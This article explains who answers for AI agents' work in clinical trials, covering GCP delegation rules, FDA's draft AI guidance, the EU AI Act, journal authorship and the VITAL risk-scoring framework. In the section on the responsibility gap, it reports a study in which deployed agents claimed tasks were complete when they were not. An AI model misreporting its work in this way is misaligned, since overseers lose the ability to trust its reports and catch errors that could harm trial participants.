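# Human accountability for the work of AI agents in clinical research

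## Clinical research, AI agents and what it means to answer for an output

Clinical research studies health and disease in people, either by giving them a treatment and recording what happens or by examining existing records. Regulators use the results to decide which drugs companies may sell, and doctors use them to choose treatments. Much of the daily work is reading, copying, programming and writing, and companies and hospitals have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps by planning, using tools and acting on the results. An agent can search a hospital's records for suitable patients, or write the program that computes a trial's main result. Nobody can strike an agent off a medical register or question it at an inspection, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it produces.

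### A trial from protocol to report

Good Clinical Practice is the international standard for trials in people. Its current European text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), defines most of the roles below. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry.

Suppose a company wants to run a trial comparing a new anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an existing one. The company is the sponsor, which takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. (A university or a single physician can also be a sponsor.) The company writes a protocol, which sets out the trial's objectives, design and methods, including who may take part. It may hire a contract research organisation, a firm that runs parts of trials for a fee.

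The protocol then goes to an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. The committee reads the protocol, the consent form, the recruitment advertisements and any plan to pay participants. The guideline recommends at least five members, one of them from outside the medical sciences and one independent of the hospital. No participant may join until the committee has documented its approval, and the committee continues to review the trial while it runs.

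At each hospital, or site, that recruits participants, an investigator, usually a physician, is responsible for the conduct of the trial. The investigator's staff look for patients who meet the protocol's criteria, explain the trial and obtain signed consent. A physician on the team makes the medical decisions, such as whether a patient is eligible and whether the drug might have caused a bleed. Each participant is randomly assigned one of the two drugs, and in a double-blind trial neither the participants nor the staff who treat them know which one.

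Much of the data collection in clinical research is manual. In the traditional process described in *Data Flow Construction and Quality Evaluation of Electronic Source Data*, a research coordinator reads the hospital's electronic record and types the values into the trial database, and a monitor later visits to compare the entries with the originals. According to *Accelerating eSource scale-up in oncology clinical trials*, staff re-enter more than half of all trial data elements this way. A trial or registry can need thousands of variables, as *Development and validation of an open-source pipeline* notes.

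People make mistakes when they process clinical research data. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled error rate was 6.57% of fields, about one in fifteen, when staff extracted data from medical records. It was 0.29% when one person keyed data into a database and 0.14% when two people did so independently. These papers predate most of today's software, and differences in how researchers count errors can by themselves change a rate by a factor of two or more. But those differences are unlikely to explain why the error rate for extracting data from records was more than twenty times the rate for one person keying it in.

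The data manager builds the database, writes automatic checks for missing or implausible values, and sends queries to the sites. The sponsor's staff may change what an investigator entered only with a justification, the investigator's prior agreement and a record of the change. Once the data are clean enough, the data manager restricts editing, normally before anyone learns who received which drug.

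Meanwhile the statistician has worked out how many participants the trial needs and written the statistical analysis plan, which fixes how the team will analyse the data, ideally before anyone has seen the results. The plan also states which participants each analysis will include. A programmer turns the plan into code that produces the tables and figures. A medical writer then drafts the clinical study report, which combines the clinical and statistical accounts of the trial, and the sponsor submits it to the regulator.

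In observational studies, researchers don't assign treatments. They take existing hospital records, insurance claims or registries, define a group of patients and compare what happened to them. An ethics committee may still review the study, and the statistician and programmer do similar work as in a trial. But doctors and clerks recorded the data for care or billing, not to answer the study's question, so someone has to decide, for example, which diagnosis codes count as a blood clot. Good Clinical Practice covers trials of treatments, not these studies, although a new annex, in effect from 15 January 2027, deals with trials that draw some of their data from such records.

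### What an AI agent is

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent is given a goal. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, defines an agentic system as software that works towards objectives set by people. It plans, looks up information, uses tools, coordinates the parts of a job and exchanges information with its users or with other software.

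An agent works in a loop, as the glossary for clinicians in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) explains. The agent takes in the current state of the task, chooses a next step, acts through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan. Suppose a coordinator asks an agent for patients who might qualify for the anticoagulant trial. The agent splits the protocol's criteria into separate searches and queries the hospital database for the right diagnoses. The query returns 400 records, but many have no platelet count (platelets are cells that help blood clot). So the agent changes its plan, finds that the laboratory stores the test under a second name, and searches again. After many more rounds it produces a list of 30 patients with a one-line explanation for each. The language model chooses the steps, while the software around it, which Kantor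 calls the harness, runs the tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps the log. In larger systems one agent divides the work among others.

A chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, but Kantor points out that an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of runs, and the user often never sees their content. The list of 30 that the coordinator receives can look entirely reasonable and still depend on a bad search near the start, because later steps build on earlier ones. The fault can also lie between steps. In an example from Burugupalli and colleagues, one component of an agent correctly extracts a trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrolment figures, but the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity, so the resulting ranking of sites is misleading. They drew on interviews with 18 specialists, so the example illustrates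 a kind of failure but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

Reading the log helps less than one would hope. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, add that a model's explanations of its own output do not reliably reflect how it produced that output.

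Designers can make an agent's log easier to follow by limiting what the agent can do. *LesionAgent* (2026) presents an agent that tracks tumours across a patient's successive CT scans. It acts only through a fixed set of tools, logs every action as a tool call that a clinician can follow, and runs no newly generated code on patient data. For comparison, the developers gave the same language model a general programming environment, where it could build any analysis it needed. This setup is more flexible, but a clinician reviewing the work has to read code as well as scans.

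### Accountability, responsibility and liability

When a coordinator copies a number into a database, the investigator answers for that work, and a court may order the hospital to pay if a patient is harmed. In everyday speech, all three are "responsible". The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes between responsibility, liability and accountability. Responsibility can refer to the causal link between an actor and an outcome, and liability to adverse legal consequences. Accountability is an expectation that guides conduct, allows people to explain the reasons for their decisions and, after a bad outcome, implies action to secure a better one. In a trial, accountability amounts to the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an output, correct it and bear the consequences.

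Good Clinical Practice uses "responsibility" for something close to answering for an output. Under the European Medicines Agency text, sponsors and investigators may pass activities to others but "retain overall responsibility" for them. The legal requirements this creates are a separate subject.

Having to answer for an outcome is also different from being to blame for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) treat having to answer as an obligation to give reasons. If an agent's list leads a site to enrol a patient who then bleeds badly, the investigator owes that patient an account. She may be able to justify the enrolment because the patient met every criterion and the decision was right. Or she may have an excuse if, for example, the laboratory had swapped two samples and no reasonable check would have revealed it. She is open to blame only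 if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who should pay compensation.

Agents make this arrangement harder to sustain because they can create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person can fairly be held to answer for it. On this view, people can answer only for what they could control or foresee, and someone who starts an agent controls almost none of its individual steps. Similarly, on the philosopher David Shoemaker's account, people are answerable for an act only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it.

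Baum and colleagues reply that the person in charge had the opportunity earlier, in deciding what the agent was allowed to do, when it had to stop and ask, and how often anyone would inspect its work. Her role obliged her to take those precautions, so she must answer for harm within the scope of that role even if she did everything properly. The company that built the agent may also have to answer for the harm, but that does not reduce her share.

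This reply suits clinical trials rather well, since trials assign roles and duties in writing before they start. But Baum and colleagues analyse only one person supervising an agent, and they set aside cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. Several people nearly always share the oversight of a trial, and a commercial sponsor is an institution, so the argument applies more securely to an investigator at one site than to the sponsor.

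Lotz and Wenzel hold that only people who can check a result can bear responsibility for it. Baum and colleagues hold that an injured party is still owed an answer even when the overseer cannot reconstruct what the agent did. They disagree about what someone owes after harm, but they largely agree about what to do beforehand, because Baum and colleagues also conclude that nobody should deploy an agent whose work they cannot genuinely oversee.

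### Routine tasks and consequential outputs

A routine task can produce a consequential output. A task is routine if it is repetitive, follows a fixed rule, and has a result that someone can check against a source or standard. An output is consequential if it can change a participant's treatment or safety, a trial's result, or a regulatory or clinical decision. Giving agents the routine tasks may therefore not keep all the consequential work for people.

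Copying a laboratory value is routine work. Suppose the anticoagulant protocol excludes anyone with fewer than 75 billion platelets per litre of blood, because such patients already bleed easily. The hospital record shows 57, but the copy in the trial database shows 75. Anyone who compared the two would spot the swapped digits in seconds. If nobody does, the investigator, who relies on such data to judge eligibility, enrols a patient the protocol was meant to exclude, and that patient starts taking a drug that makes bleeding worse.

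The second case involves no patient directly. The statistical analysis plan calls for an analysis of participants who took their medication as instructed, excluding those who missed 20% or more of their doses. The programmer, or an agent doing the programmer's work, writes a condition that removes only those who missed more than 20%, so participants who missed exactly 20% stay in. The rule was fixed and the code is easy to compare with the plan, but in a small trial a few wrongly included participants can change the estimate that a regulator reads.

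The consequences of an error also depend on how the output is used. The same miscopied platelet count would do little damage in a rough tally of how many patients a hospital might recruit. An output can also be difficult to produce without being consequential. For example, a summary of rival companies' trials for an internal seminar takes judgement to write but may change nothing.

### In the loop and on the loop

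An AI system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its output before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it proceeds by default while a person supervises and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They distinguish the two by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output would result, the person is in the loop, so a mandatory sign-off counts even if it has become perfunctory. This test concerns cause and effect, and they stress that effective oversight also requires capacity, information and authority.

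*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates three categories of oversight with examples from trials. A researcher is in the loop when she reviews the potential participants that a system selects. Staff are on the loop when a system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on those it cannot handle, such as cases where the cause is in doubt. The third category, human in command, covers a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's predictions about safety risks. By the test of Baum and Laux, that researcher is in the loop if nothing happens until she decides. By the same test, the staff in the side-effect example are on the loop for reports that the system completes alone, but in the loop for any report that waits for their decision.

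The distinction thus applies to individual decisions rather than whole systems, which matters for agents because nobody can approve every step of a long chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. In the anticoagulant trial, an agent might search the records overnight while a coordinator, who is on the loop, watches for failed queries and can halt the run. In the morning the list goes to the investigator, who is in the loop because no patient on it can join the trial until she confirms that the patient is eligible.

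## Who is accountable under the rules

An investigator who confirms that a patient is eligible for a trial is accountable for that decision, whether a coordinator or an AI agent drew up the list of patients. Sponsors are likewise accountable for the analysis and the trial report, and authors for the journal article. Regulators have begun to publish recommendations on AI, mostly about how to test a system and how closely to supervise it. These recommendations leave the existing roles in place. Some bioethicists doubt that these roles are enough, because a person can hold one without being able to check the agent's work.

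### What sponsors and investigators may delegate

The European Medicines Agency text of Good Clinical Practice applies to treatment trials whose results are intended for a regulator. It is a guideline, worded mostly as what people "should" do, and national law determines how far it binds them.

An investigator may delegate trial activities to "other persons or parties". She should make sure they are suitably qualified and know the relevant parts of the protocol, and keep a record of who does what. How closely she supervises them depends on the importance of the data and the risk to participants. Even when the sponsor finds a firm to help the site, the investigator decides whether that firm is suitable. A qualified physician (or, where appropriate, a dentist) who is an investigator or sub-investigator must be responsible for medical care and medical decisions. A sub-investigator is a team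 member who carries out important trial procedures or makes important trial decisions under the investigator's supervision.

A sponsor may transfer any or all of its activities to a service provider, such as a contract research organisation. They should document the transfer in a written agreement, and the sponsor keeps every activity that the agreement does not specifically transfer. The sponsor should also assess whether the provider is suitable and oversee the important work, including any that the provider subcontracts. If a trial has several sponsors, all of them bear any responsibility that their agreement does not assign.

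The natural reading of the rules is that an AI agent is a computerised system that somebody uses. It does not fit the description of someone to whom a sponsor or investigator can delegate, because a service provider is by definition a person or an organisation, and the people who work on a trial should have the education, training and experience for their tasks. If a vendor runs the agent on the sponsor's behalf, the vendor is the service provider, and the sponsor is still accountable for the results.

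The table shows who answers for the main outputs of a trial under the guideline.

| Output | Who answers for it | What the guideline expects |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that a patient is eligible | Investigator | A qualified physician on the site's team takes responsibility for medical decisions |
| Record of consent | Investigator | The investigator or the staff member who led the discussion signs and dates the form |
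| Judgement on whether the drug caused a serious adverse event | Investigator | The investigator reports the event to the sponsor immediately and assesses its cause |
| Data that the site reports | Investigator | The investigator reviews and endorses the data at agreed milestones |
| Analysis programs and their results | Sponsor | The sponsor documents quality control and keeps the programming records |
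| Clinical study report | Sponsor | The sponsor provides the report to the regulator, and a coordinating investigator may also sign it |

The sponsor, usually a company, is accountable for the analysis and the report. If an agent writes the faulty condition described earlier, an analysis will include participants who missed exactly 20% of their doses when it should exclude them. The sponsor is accountable for the wrong estimate, just as it would be if a programmer had written the condition. The guideline calls for qualified biostatisticians and documented checks of their programs, but it makes the sponsor as a whole responsible for arranging both.

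### What the guideline requires of computerised systems

If an agent is a computerised system, the sponsor or investigator responsible for it has to validate it, even if another firm built it. Validation means establishing and documenting that the system can consistently meet its specified requirements, from design until retirement. How thorough the validation needs to be depends on the system's purpose and how much it could affect participants or the trial's results.

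The system should be validated before anyone uses it in the trial. Validation should cover trial-specific settings and connections with other systems, and later changes need validation according to their risk. Users need training, and developers need to know the system's intended purpose. The sponsor should also record the function and validation status of each important system it deploys, and who is responsible for managing it.

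These requirements are easier to meet with software that does the same thing every time. An agent may run a different sequence of searches from one day to the next, and the company that supplies its language model may replace the model in the middle of a trial. A new model version would presumably count as a change that needs validation. A sponsor can test an agent on hundreds of records with known answers and decide in advance how often it has to be correct. But the test only establishes an error rate, and the investigator still has to make a decision about each individual patient.

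The guideline allows for some actions by machines. For example, a correction to the data may be attributed to a person or a computerised system, but a signature has to come from an individual.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a method for deciding how much evidence a sponsor needs before it relies on an AI model. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025, covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its recommendations are not binding. They consist of seven steps:

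1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and whether other evidence will also count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

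Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm if the decision is wrong. Sponsors rate the two independently.

FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The model alone would decide who goes home, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

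An AI system inspects images of every vial of Drug B to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, and FDA rates the model risk as medium.

A sponsor can thus reduce model risk by adding independent evidence, although the consequence of a wrong decision stays the same. Human approval can add such evidence, depending on how it is done. In the anticoagulant trial, an investigator who compares each listed patient's platelet count with the laboratory report adds evidence, so the agent's list has less influence on the decision. If she only reads the list and signs it, there is still a human in the loop, but she adds no evidence, and the agent's influence stays about as high as if nobody had looked.

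The rating determines how much the sponsor has to show. FDA may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on a long list, including the model's inputs and outputs, architecture and development data. High-risk models also have to meet stricter performance criteria. A sponsor whose agent runs on a commercial language model will find it hard to provide all this information, since it is unlikely to know much about the data another company used to train the model. FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the rating and the plan with the agency early.

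The draft does not apply to drug discovery. It also excludes uses that make operations more efficient, such as internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. An agent that schedules monitoring visits is normally outside the draft. An agent that drafts the clinical study report seems to be outside it too, but if it leaves a serious side effect out of the safety summary, it is hard to argue that its use did not affect safety. A use that falls outside the draft is still subject to Good Clinical Practice, so the sponsor answers for the report either way. FDA similarly says that sponsors monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market remain responsible for their legal duties "regardless of the technology utilized".

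The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. FDA based the draft partly on its experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components, received between 2016 and 2023, before today's kind of agents were common. The timing of a final version is hard to predict. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left. It quoted Tala Fakhouri, a contact person for the draft, as saying that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI efforts.

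Readers looking for the guidance may also be confused because, since November 2026, FDA has written "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which applies to federal agencies generally, and warns that both terms may appear during the transition. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but FDA now uses the term for any AI.

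### Human oversight in the joint principles and the EU AI Act

In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) devotes a sentence or two to each. Only one principle mentions oversight. It calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model risk, concepts that FDA's draft also uses.

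Another principle calls for tests of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". For the anticoagulant trial, this would mean the sponsor should measure both how often the agent's list is right and how many of its mistakes the investigator catches.

None of the ten principles specifies who is accountable. One calls for adherence to existing legal and good-practice standards, so accountability again rests with the sponsor and the investigator.

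Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Baum and colleagues argue that for agents, "unexpected performance" should include patterns that emerge only over many actions. For instance, an agent that screens patients might make a defensible choice in every case and still pass over most patients whose records come from one clinic.

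Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and many uses in drug development probably do not belong to that class. An AI system is high-risk under the Act mainly if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices do, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. That list includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not drug development as such. An agent that cleans trial data or writes analysis code meets neither condition. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, although it is less clear that this exemption covers a general-purpose agent that a company buys and uses in a trial. An agent that helps to diagnose or treat individual patients could be high-risk, because it might count as a medical device.

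As adopted in 2024, the Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A sponsor that thinks Article 14 might apply to its agent should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### Why an agent cannot be an author

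Trial results also reach doctors through journals, which have their own rules about who is accountable for a paper. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several scientific papers listed it as a co-author. Most publishers and journals have since prohibited this, according to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026).

The ban exists because an author has to take responsibility for the work. If someone questions the data after publication, a person must be able to respond. Authors also have to consent to publication, which requires someone who can make an informed choice based on their own values.

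Resnik and colleagues argue that better agents do not change this. They hold that someone is morally responsible for an act if they caused it, had a duty connected with it, and are a moral agent, meaning a being we would say has moral duties. They compare an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, though a parent who failed to supervise the child may be. An AI agent can likewise cause an error in a paper, but they argue that current agents do not understand moral principles and have no inner motivation to follow them. They acknowledge that some philosophers have less demanding criteria for moral agency and would say current systems have a degree of it.

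One objection is that a paper might have no eligible author. Suppose an agent designs the analysis, runs it and writes the manuscript, while the scientist only reads the result and suggests minor changes. The agent cannot be an author under the rules, and the scientist has not contributed enough to be one. Resnik and colleagues reply that scientists should be substantially involved from the start. Those who were not might still qualify by auditing the data, reproducing the experimental work or proposing another interpretation of the results, although this is less than ideal. A scientist who has audited the data can answer questions about them, which is the purpose of the requirement, so the extra work is useful even though it may seem odd to create it so that someone qualifies as an author.

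Others would drop the requirement because they think authorship standards should change with the technology. Resnik and colleagues respond that someone has to be responsible for flawed data because it can harm the public, for example when a regulator approves a medical product based on a faulty analysis. They think scientists who use agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the resulting research. They also concede that a scientist may not know every decision an autonomous agent made.

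### The responsibility gap, and whether the law closes it

In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) argue that heavy reliance on agents may leave nobody fully responsible for an error. An agent cannot be accountable because it lacks moral agency. The people who work with it would not be fully responsible either if they had too little training, did not know the agent's limitations, or could not check its results, for instance because the results were too complicated to understand. Hosseini and colleagues compare such researchers to drivers who crash while relying on a Tesla's driving assistance.

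These three situations do not support the argument equally well. If a coordinator was not trained to use the agent, or was not told about its known weaknesses, Good Clinical Practice made that the job of the investigator or the sponsor, so responsibility moves to them instead of disappearing. The comparison with drivers has a similar problem, since we usually do blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. The remaining situation, in which a competent and well-informed person cannot check the result, is the difficult one.

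Even then, someone is arguably already accountable under the rules. The sponsor and the investigator remain responsible for whatever they hand over, and default rules assign responsibility for any activity that their agreements don't mention. If a participant in the anticoagulant trial bleeds because an agent misread a platelet count, an inspector knows whom to question.

Investigators in a trial also routinely answer for results they cannot verify themselves. An investigator relies on the central laboratory's platelet counts without repeating them because the laboratory has validated its methods and tests them regularly, but she still answers for her decision. On this view, an agent is another source that she needs good grounds to trust. The comparison is fair only to the extent that the agent has been through comparable testing on the task in question. A platelet count is a single, well-defined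 measurement, while an agent's task may differ somewhat with each protocol and hospital.

Critics of this reply can accept that the rules name someone and still object that a person who cannot check an output is accountable in name only. She can sign the eligibility form and meet the inspector, but she can't explain why the agent considered the patient eligible, and if the agent was wrong, she had no realistic chance of noticing. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a paper about AI in applications to ethics committees and similar bodies, makes a related point when it concludes that humans must be in charge, not just in the loop, if others are to hold them accountable.

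Baum and colleagues derive the overseer's duty to answer for the agent's work from the precautions available to her beforehand, and they explain what being in charge involves more fully than most. Before the agent starts, the overseer gives it what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person. After each run, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

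For this to work, the overseer must be able to express the agenda as reasons, not just as a closed list of rules, compare the agent's actions with it, and change it before the next run. A log of a million justifications fails this standard if no human can read it, even if every justification is correct. The overseer also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite a study of agents in live use, some of which reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed they were not.

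When harm occurs, the overseer has to show that her instructions and inspections were adequate for her role and the risk. Suppose the investigator told the agent to apply the platelet limit but gave no instruction for patients whose count was missing, and the agent accepted those patients. She cannot defend herself by saying she never saw their records, because deciding how to handle incomplete records was part of her job.

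Baum and colleagues conclude that delegating to agents creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. The kind of failure indicates whether the fault lies in how the overseer specified the agenda, how it was translated for the agent, how closely the agent followed it, or how the overseer inspected the results. The organisation that deploys the agent has its own duty to appoint a competent overseer, and the supplier has a duty to build an agent that people can oversee. Overseers do not fulfil their duty by writing instructions and keeping logs as a formality. Whether current agents can meet these demands is an open question.

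This argument is moral and has no legal force. But Good Clinical Practice supports part of it, since it calls for appropriate oversight and validated systems as well as a responsible person. An investigator who approves an agent's work as a formality has arguably fallen short of the guideline even if no patient is harmed. So the reply from existing rules is right that someone must answer for the agent's work, and that the investigator cannot escape this by showing that the work was beyond her. But she may still have been unable to check it. If nobody on the team can check an output, directly or through an independent test, the responsible course is not to use the agent for it.

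The rules are least specific about what happens inside a sponsor. A company can answer to a regulator even if nobody in it understood what an agent did. Hosseini and colleagues propose that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", one person who takes responsibility for the integrity of work that AI produced or assisted. Sponsors already have to record who manages each important computerised system, and they could add a guarantor for each agent's outputs to that record. But vouching for a system's results is a different job from managing it. The appointment would help only if the company also gave the guarantor the time and expertise to test the agent and the authority to stop it.

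## Deciding which tasks to hand to an agent

Someone at the sponsor or the site has to decide which tasks in a trial to give an agent before it starts work. A workable procedure is to describe the task and its context of use, rate the risk, and only then decide how much the agent may do alone and who reviews the result. A team that starts by assuming a physician will check everything can easily end up rating every task as safe.

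*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, written for hospitals that use AI in ordinary care, describes a similar procedure in more detail. The hospital splits a workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier based on clinical risk, time pressure, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much the task relies on a physician's judgement of the particular patient. It then raises the level of review where, for example, harm could be severe or irreversible. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who must supervise, and when a second reviewer is needed. Physicians keep some tasks entirely, including high-stakes judgements about diagnosis or treatment that are hard to verify.

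### Describing the task

"Screening patients" is too broad to rate. In the anticoagulant trial it covers at least four tasks: searching the records for the right diagnoses, reading each patient's platelet count, comparing the count with the protocol's limit, and contacting the patient. Comparing two numbers is trivial, but nobody can take back a message to a patient, and the message may mention a condition that her doctor has not yet discussed with her. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) therefore classifies AI in clinical care by the combination of a task and an action within a particular workflow. The same agent can have different ratings for finding a patient and for writing to her.

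A task's risk also depends on the patient's condition. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low risk, but *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* points out that the risk is higher if the patient has severe symptoms, recent low blood pressure or signs of worsening kidney function. The paper proposes that the system reassess the risk for each patient and take missing information into account.

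Burugupalli and colleagues recommend a written statement of the context of use, covering the users, the objective, the permitted data sources, the connected systems and the decisions that the output will influence. It also lists prohibited actions, the points at which the agent must hand over to a person, and the team's assumptions about human oversight. For the screening agent, the statement might say that coordinators at one hospital use it to list possible participants. The agent may read diagnoses and laboratory results but may not change a record or contact anyone. It must hand a case over to a person if the patient's platelet count is missing or more than two weeks old, and the investigator confirms eligibility from the original laboratory report.

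The specialists Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed thought that agents suit structured, observable processes better than variable and poorly standardised ones. A team that cannot agree on a description of the task has probably picked one that isn't ready for an agent.

### Checking, undoing and harm

The tasks best suited to an agent are those whose results someone can check against a source or standard in much less time than the work itself would take. For example, a person can check each platelet count in the trial database against its laboratory report. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which classifies systems that automate research, notes that automation has advanced faster in computational and formal sciences, where machines can read and rerun the products and checking takes fairly little effort. Automation remains more constrained in medicine, partly because medical evidence comes in many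 forms and someone has to answer for the conclusions.

Much of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, involves analysing existing data, and *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) describes it as well suited to AI for that reason. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research*, an agent with human checks along the way produced practically the same disease estimates as traditional programming, in 80% to 90% less time. The researchers could confirm that the estimates matched because they had a second, independent way of producing them from the same data.

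Many causal questions have no such reference answer. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Tools in Health Research*, a perspective in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes how researchers asked an AI system for the causal effect of smoking on heart attacks. In one attempt, the code ran and produced statistics but left out the causal methods that epidemiologists routinely use. In another, the system drew a causal diagram with little connection to medical knowledge, then ignored it in the analysis. A reviewer who only checked that the program ran might well have accepted both. An epidemiologist would have had a better chance of noticing the problems, so whether a team can check a task depends on who is on the team.

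Whether someone can undo an error often depends on when they notice it. A coordinator can correct a miscopied platelet count in seconds, with no harm done if nobody has relied on it. Once a patient has taken an anticoagulant because of the wrong count, correcting the database does not undo the dose. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* likewise considers whether staff can correct an error before it reaches a patient. Design errors gradually become harder to undo as work on the protocol advances.

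*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm from an error could be. Errors in the lowest tier mainly disrupt administration or breach privacy. In the second tier, they misinform patients, and in the third, they influence diagnosis or treatment, even if a clinician signs off. In the highest tier, they can cause immediate harm.

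This scheme fits patient care better than it fits trials. An error in a trial's main analysis may harm only patients who take the drug later, not the participants. A trial team should therefore consider future patients as well as participants. It should also consider people the agent passes over, who may never learn they could have joined.

### How VITAL scores a task

VITAL, the framework that Burugupalli and colleagues published in November 2026, turns judgements like these into a number. They work at the drug company AstraZeneca, the contract research organisation IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. They drew on 113 documents, a comparison of existing regulations and standards, and their 18 interviews. Of the documents, 72 were peer-reviewed publications and the rest were regulatory texts, preprints and industry literature. Only five of the 113 dealt with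 limits on autonomy and approval gates, so the autonomy scale probably owes more to its developers' judgement than to published evidence.

An assessor begins by placing the agent on a ladder of ten levels, which gives the base risk, A.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Finds a passage in the protocol |
| A2 | Summarises without judging | Extracts the visit schedule |
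| A3 | Describes patterns | Points out that a protocol has many visits |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores the burden on participants with a rubric |
| A5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks possible endpoints |
| A6 | Recommends on the basis of several changing signals | Ranks hospitals by staffing, location and competing trials |
| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
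| A8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings |
| A9 | Balances competing objectives | Divides monitoring effort between cost, speed and risk |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its own feasibility scores |

If a use falls between two levels, the assessor may choose a half-step. The rating should reflect what the agent could do through its tools and credentials if a control failed, and not only what its instructions allow. If an agent that sends reminders logs in with an account that can edit trial data, the assessor has to count that access. Human review does not lower the score either, because assessors rate the risk before they consider controls. (Under FDA's draft guidance, by contrast, independent evidence can lower the model risk.)

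The assessor then multiplies the base risk by three factors:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | Not used |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | Not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

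A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to just under 10 is moderate, 10 to just under 20 is high, 20 to just under 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. The category determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the agent needs.

Patient impact also sets a minimum risk category, whatever the score. An agent that affects eligibility is at least high risk. One that directly affects care is at least very high risk, and it is critical if it is also at A7 or above.

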